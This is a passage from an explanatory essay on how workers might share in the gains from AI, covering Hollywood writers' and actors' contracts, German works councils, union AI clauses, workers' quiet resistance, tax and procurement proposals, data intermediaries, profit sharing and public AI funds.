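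Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) argues that unions protect their members but keep the industry from becoming more efficient. It compares the writers to British print workers, who struck for a year against computers that let journalists typeset their own articles. The printers lost because Rupert Murdoch's newspapers had secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in London, where staff produced the papers without them. Writers would likewise lose their leverage if studios could make shows that people want to watch without them. The comparison is weaker as an objection to the contract itself, because the Guild originally demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts but accepted terms that leave studios free to use the new tools. By June 2026 studios and creative workers were moving towards cautious adoption, according to *Hollywood's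 AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026).

The contract that writers ratified in April 2026 keeps the earlier terms until 2030 but adds little about AI. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild, which can ask to discuss payment. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) points out that the studios refused to promise any payment. The largest gain was for the writers' health fund, which the WGA estimates will get at least $321 million in extra contributions. The industry had been shrinking and the fund was under strain, so writers probably had less leverage than in 2023 and a more urgent use for it.

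Actors reached their own agreement in 2026, covering performers that AI generates from scratch. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, was expected to demand that producers pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned. Studios rejected this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, they agreed instead that a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If the two sides disagree, the union can seek damages larger than an actor's fee.

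The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the protection depends on what arbitrators decide. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator argues that this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a process he expects to take about a month. That may work while synthetic actors save little money, but a month's delay will not stop many producers if synthetic actors become much cheaper.

### Works councils, board seats and AI clauses

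Dockers and writers won their terms by striking or threatening to strike. In Germany, the law gives employees a say before a dispute begins. Staff can elect a *works council*, which has a right to information about new technology and must agree before the employer installs systems that monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Employees of larger companies also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers.

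Germany had required many companies to give workers a third of their board seats, but in 1994 it dropped the requirement for newly founded ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded just before and just after the change. Those with worker directors had more capital per employee and outsourced less, contrary to employers' usual objection that owners will invest less if workers can demand a share of the returns. However, they did not pay higher wages than similar firms. Workers with a third of the seats can argue about investment, but the owners can still outvote them.

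The evidence on works councils is more mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a council had somewhat less digital technology than those without one. But where much of the work was physically demanding, councils were associated with more of it. Councils may welcome machines that reduce physical strain and distrust those that threaten jobs or are used to monitor workers. Firms with councils also differ from others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that councils caused the difference.

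Neither study suggests that giving workers a say in company decisions raises pay by itself. It probably helps more with job security and with how firms introduce machines. German factory workers mostly kept their jobs when their employers brought in robots, but fewer young people found factory work.

In the United States, workers usually get such rights only if their union negotiates them. Las Vegas hotel workers won contracts in 2023 that provide advance notice of new technology, retraining, and severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if the technology eliminates their job. The severance makes replacing experienced workers more expensive, but it gives those who stay no share of the gain. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for advertisements requires actors' informed consent and payment when advertisers use AI.

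Such clauses protect workers only if they are enforced. The journalists' contract at the news organisation Politico required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would materially affect their work. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the contract in the way it introduced AI features. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so few have a union contract to enforce.

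### Quiet resistance

Workers without a union can still deliberately work slowly. Frederick Taylor complained that factory workers did this because they expected employers to cut the piece rate if they produced more. Workers who fear that AI will lower their pay have a similar reason to limit their effort.

In a 2026 survey commissioned by an AI vendor, 29% of workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans. Vendors can use such figures to sell help with adoption, and the number depends on whether sabotage includes ignoring a chatbot or only more serious acts, such as feeding it false data. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a survey of 1,005 US workers by Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable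 as a reason.

The resisters in that survey earned about $65,600 a year, while those who embraced AI earned $81,500. Managers and other well-paid people are more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because they have less to fear from it, so the gap doesn't mean that resistance lowers pay.

Workers' resistance can delay a machine for a long time. In 1830 English farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines never returned on the old scale. In response to the unrest, the authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

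A worker who secretly avoids an AI tool may keep the old job for a while but doesn't gain a share of the value from automation, because asking for anything in return would reveal the resistance. Avoidance also becomes harder to hide as employers track who uses AI. If managers notice that a tool produces less than they expected, they may offer workers something in return for cooperating, but someone then has to negotiate openly.

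### Changing which AI gets built

All these arrangements take the technology's design as given. Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to influence that design, so that more AI creates expert work and less replaces experts. They argue that the market supplies too little of this "pro-worker" AI. Managers may prefer a tool that makes staff easier to replace, even if it raises output less, because owners can then keep more of the profit. AI developers have learned to sell automation, and their highest goal is AI that outperforms people at everything, so start-ups build for that market.

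One remedy is to change the tax code. In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25–34%, but software and equipment at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. If a support agent and an AI system each cost 4,000 a month before tax, rates of 25% and 5% would raise the deployer's cost to 5,000 for the agent and 4,200 for the AI. The deployer would choose the AI even if it cost as much as 4,760 before tax.

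Taxing software and wages at the same rate would slow adoption only of systems that cost more than the worker before tax. A system that costs 2,000 would still replace the agent. The change would also apply equally to a tool that replaces mechanics and one that helps them, since both are software. If governments raised the tax on software, some firms might move their investment abroad. Governments could avoid this by cutting taxes on wages instead, but they would then have to replace the lost revenue.

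Acemoglu and colleagues also want stricter antitrust enforcement, so that start-ups can pursue other ideas instead of building something a dominant company will buy. This would probably do less for workers. Builders already compete hard on price. Competition can lead to cheaper automation as easily as to better tools for experts, and deployers would still choose which to buy.

Governments are large buyers of health care and education. Public insurance pays for 43% of US health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that governments use this buying power to purchase AI that supports nurses and teachers, and set payment rules that reward its use. They point to a 2009 law that used incentives and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of US hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. Many doctors complain that the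 records added hours of typing. The law is good evidence that governments can spread a technology, but not that they can choose one that makes workers more valuable.

This difficulty applies to the whole programme, because a government can't tell which AI to subsidise if the term "pro-worker" is as unclear as Gans says. The best reply is to start with a specific problem, such as a shortage of people who can diagnose patients in rural clinics, and pay for tools that let nurses do more. Acemoglu and colleagues favour prizes, so that several teams compete and the government doesn't have to pick a winner in advance. They think federal research money for AI, almost $3 billion a year, is enough to make a difference. That may be true in a neglected field, but the five largest cloud companies were on track to invest more than 200 times as much in 2026.

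Some of these policies would also create conflicts between groups of workers. For nurses to do more with AI, states would have to loosen the licensing rules that reserve certain tasks for doctors. Patients and nurses would gain, but doctors could lose part of their wage premium, and the American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades.

The proposal closest to the dockers' bargain is to give workers property rights in their expertise, so that AI developers have to pay for it. This could slow AI development, and *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) identifies a different problem. In its model, people create content for a single AI developer and decide how much effort to put into its quality. Because their work overlaps, each person's sale weakens the others' bargaining position, as it does when workers own their records individually. Greater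 overlap lowers the price, and people stop putting effort into quality.

This happens even if negotiating costs nothing, so easier licensing would not solve the problem. The developer also pays more for typical content than for original work, which encourages everyone to produce the same thing. Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that would sell the content on everyone's behalf and divide the royalties. Their design is still preliminary, but the argument for it resembles the case for workers jointly owning their records. Songwriters have licensed their work through similar intermediaries, such as ASCAP, for a century. The US government has supervised ASCAP's pricing since 1941 because a single seller can also charge too much.

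### A share of the profits

Profit sharing gives workers part of the gain whatever technology the firm chooses. France has required it for firms with more than 100 employees since 1967, and lowered the threshold to 50 in 1990. Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar (2023) used that change to measure the effects. The labour share in the newly covered firms rose by 1.8 percentage points, mostly at the expense of profits, and lower-skilled workers' total pay went up. They found no effect on investment or productivity, which gives little support to the usual objection that profit sharing discourages investment.

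French firms that owe a profit-sharing payment pay employees about 10.5% of their pre-tax profit on average. If the deployer with six agents made a profit of 22,000 a month and shared 10.5% of it, each agent would get 385 more a month. The four who left would get nothing, so profit sharing favours insiders as much as the dock agreement did. It also fails if the profit goes to another firm. If the builder raised its monthly licence fee by 12,000, the deployer's profit would fall to 10,000 and each agent's payment to 175.

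Employee ownership has the same limits but gives workers a claim that can outlast their job. A 2016 analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues, covering about 57,000 firms, found that employee-owned firms performed very slightly better than others. The main danger is that workers can lose their jobs and savings together. Employees of United Airlines accepted lower pay in 1994 in return for 55% of the company, which went bankrupt in 2002. AI makes this risk worse because customers may no longer need a firm whose staff AI can replace.

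A public fund spreads the risk over many companies and includes people who never worked for any of them. *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), from the British research institute IFOW, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI have all backed some form of public stake in AI. The proposals include a 50% tax, public shareholdings and wealth funds.

IFOW objects that Britain can't copy this because it has no AI giants to tax, while British workers' know-how flows to American companies through the software they use. A country can still buy foreign shares. Norway's oil fund, for example, owns more than 1% of Nvidia. But the market price already includes the profits investors expect, so a fund that pays it gains only if AI companies do better than expected. To transfer money from today's owners, a government has to tax them or get shares at a discount, and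 both are far easier with companies under its jurisdiction.

The amounts would also be modest for now. Half of Nvidia's profit, at its latest quarterly rate, would come to about $380 a year for each American. A fund would matter much more if most income came from owning machines, and it would need to invest before that happened.

Since 1982, Alaska's oil fund has paid every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time. But the state's politicians control the payment, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. Unlike the dockers in 1971, residents could not respond by withholding work, only through the courts and at elections.
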